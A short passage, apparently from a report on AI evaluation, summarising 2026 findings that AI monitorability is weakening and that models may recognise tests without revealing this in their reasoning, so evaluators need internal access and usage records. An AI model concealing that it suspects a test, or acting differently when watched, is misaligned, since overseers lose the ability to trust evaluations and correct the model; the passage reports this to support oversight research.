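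Monitoring models outside tests is also getting harder. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026), Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues report that many of the properties that let people monitor AI systems are weakening, some faster than AISI had expected.

Apollo Research (2026) argues that evaluators need to examine a model's internal workings, because a model may suspect it is being tested without writing this in its reasoning. Evaluators would also need records of how the model behaves in ordinary use, most of which the developer holds. As models get better at recognising tests, outside evaluators will depend more on access that only developers can give them.
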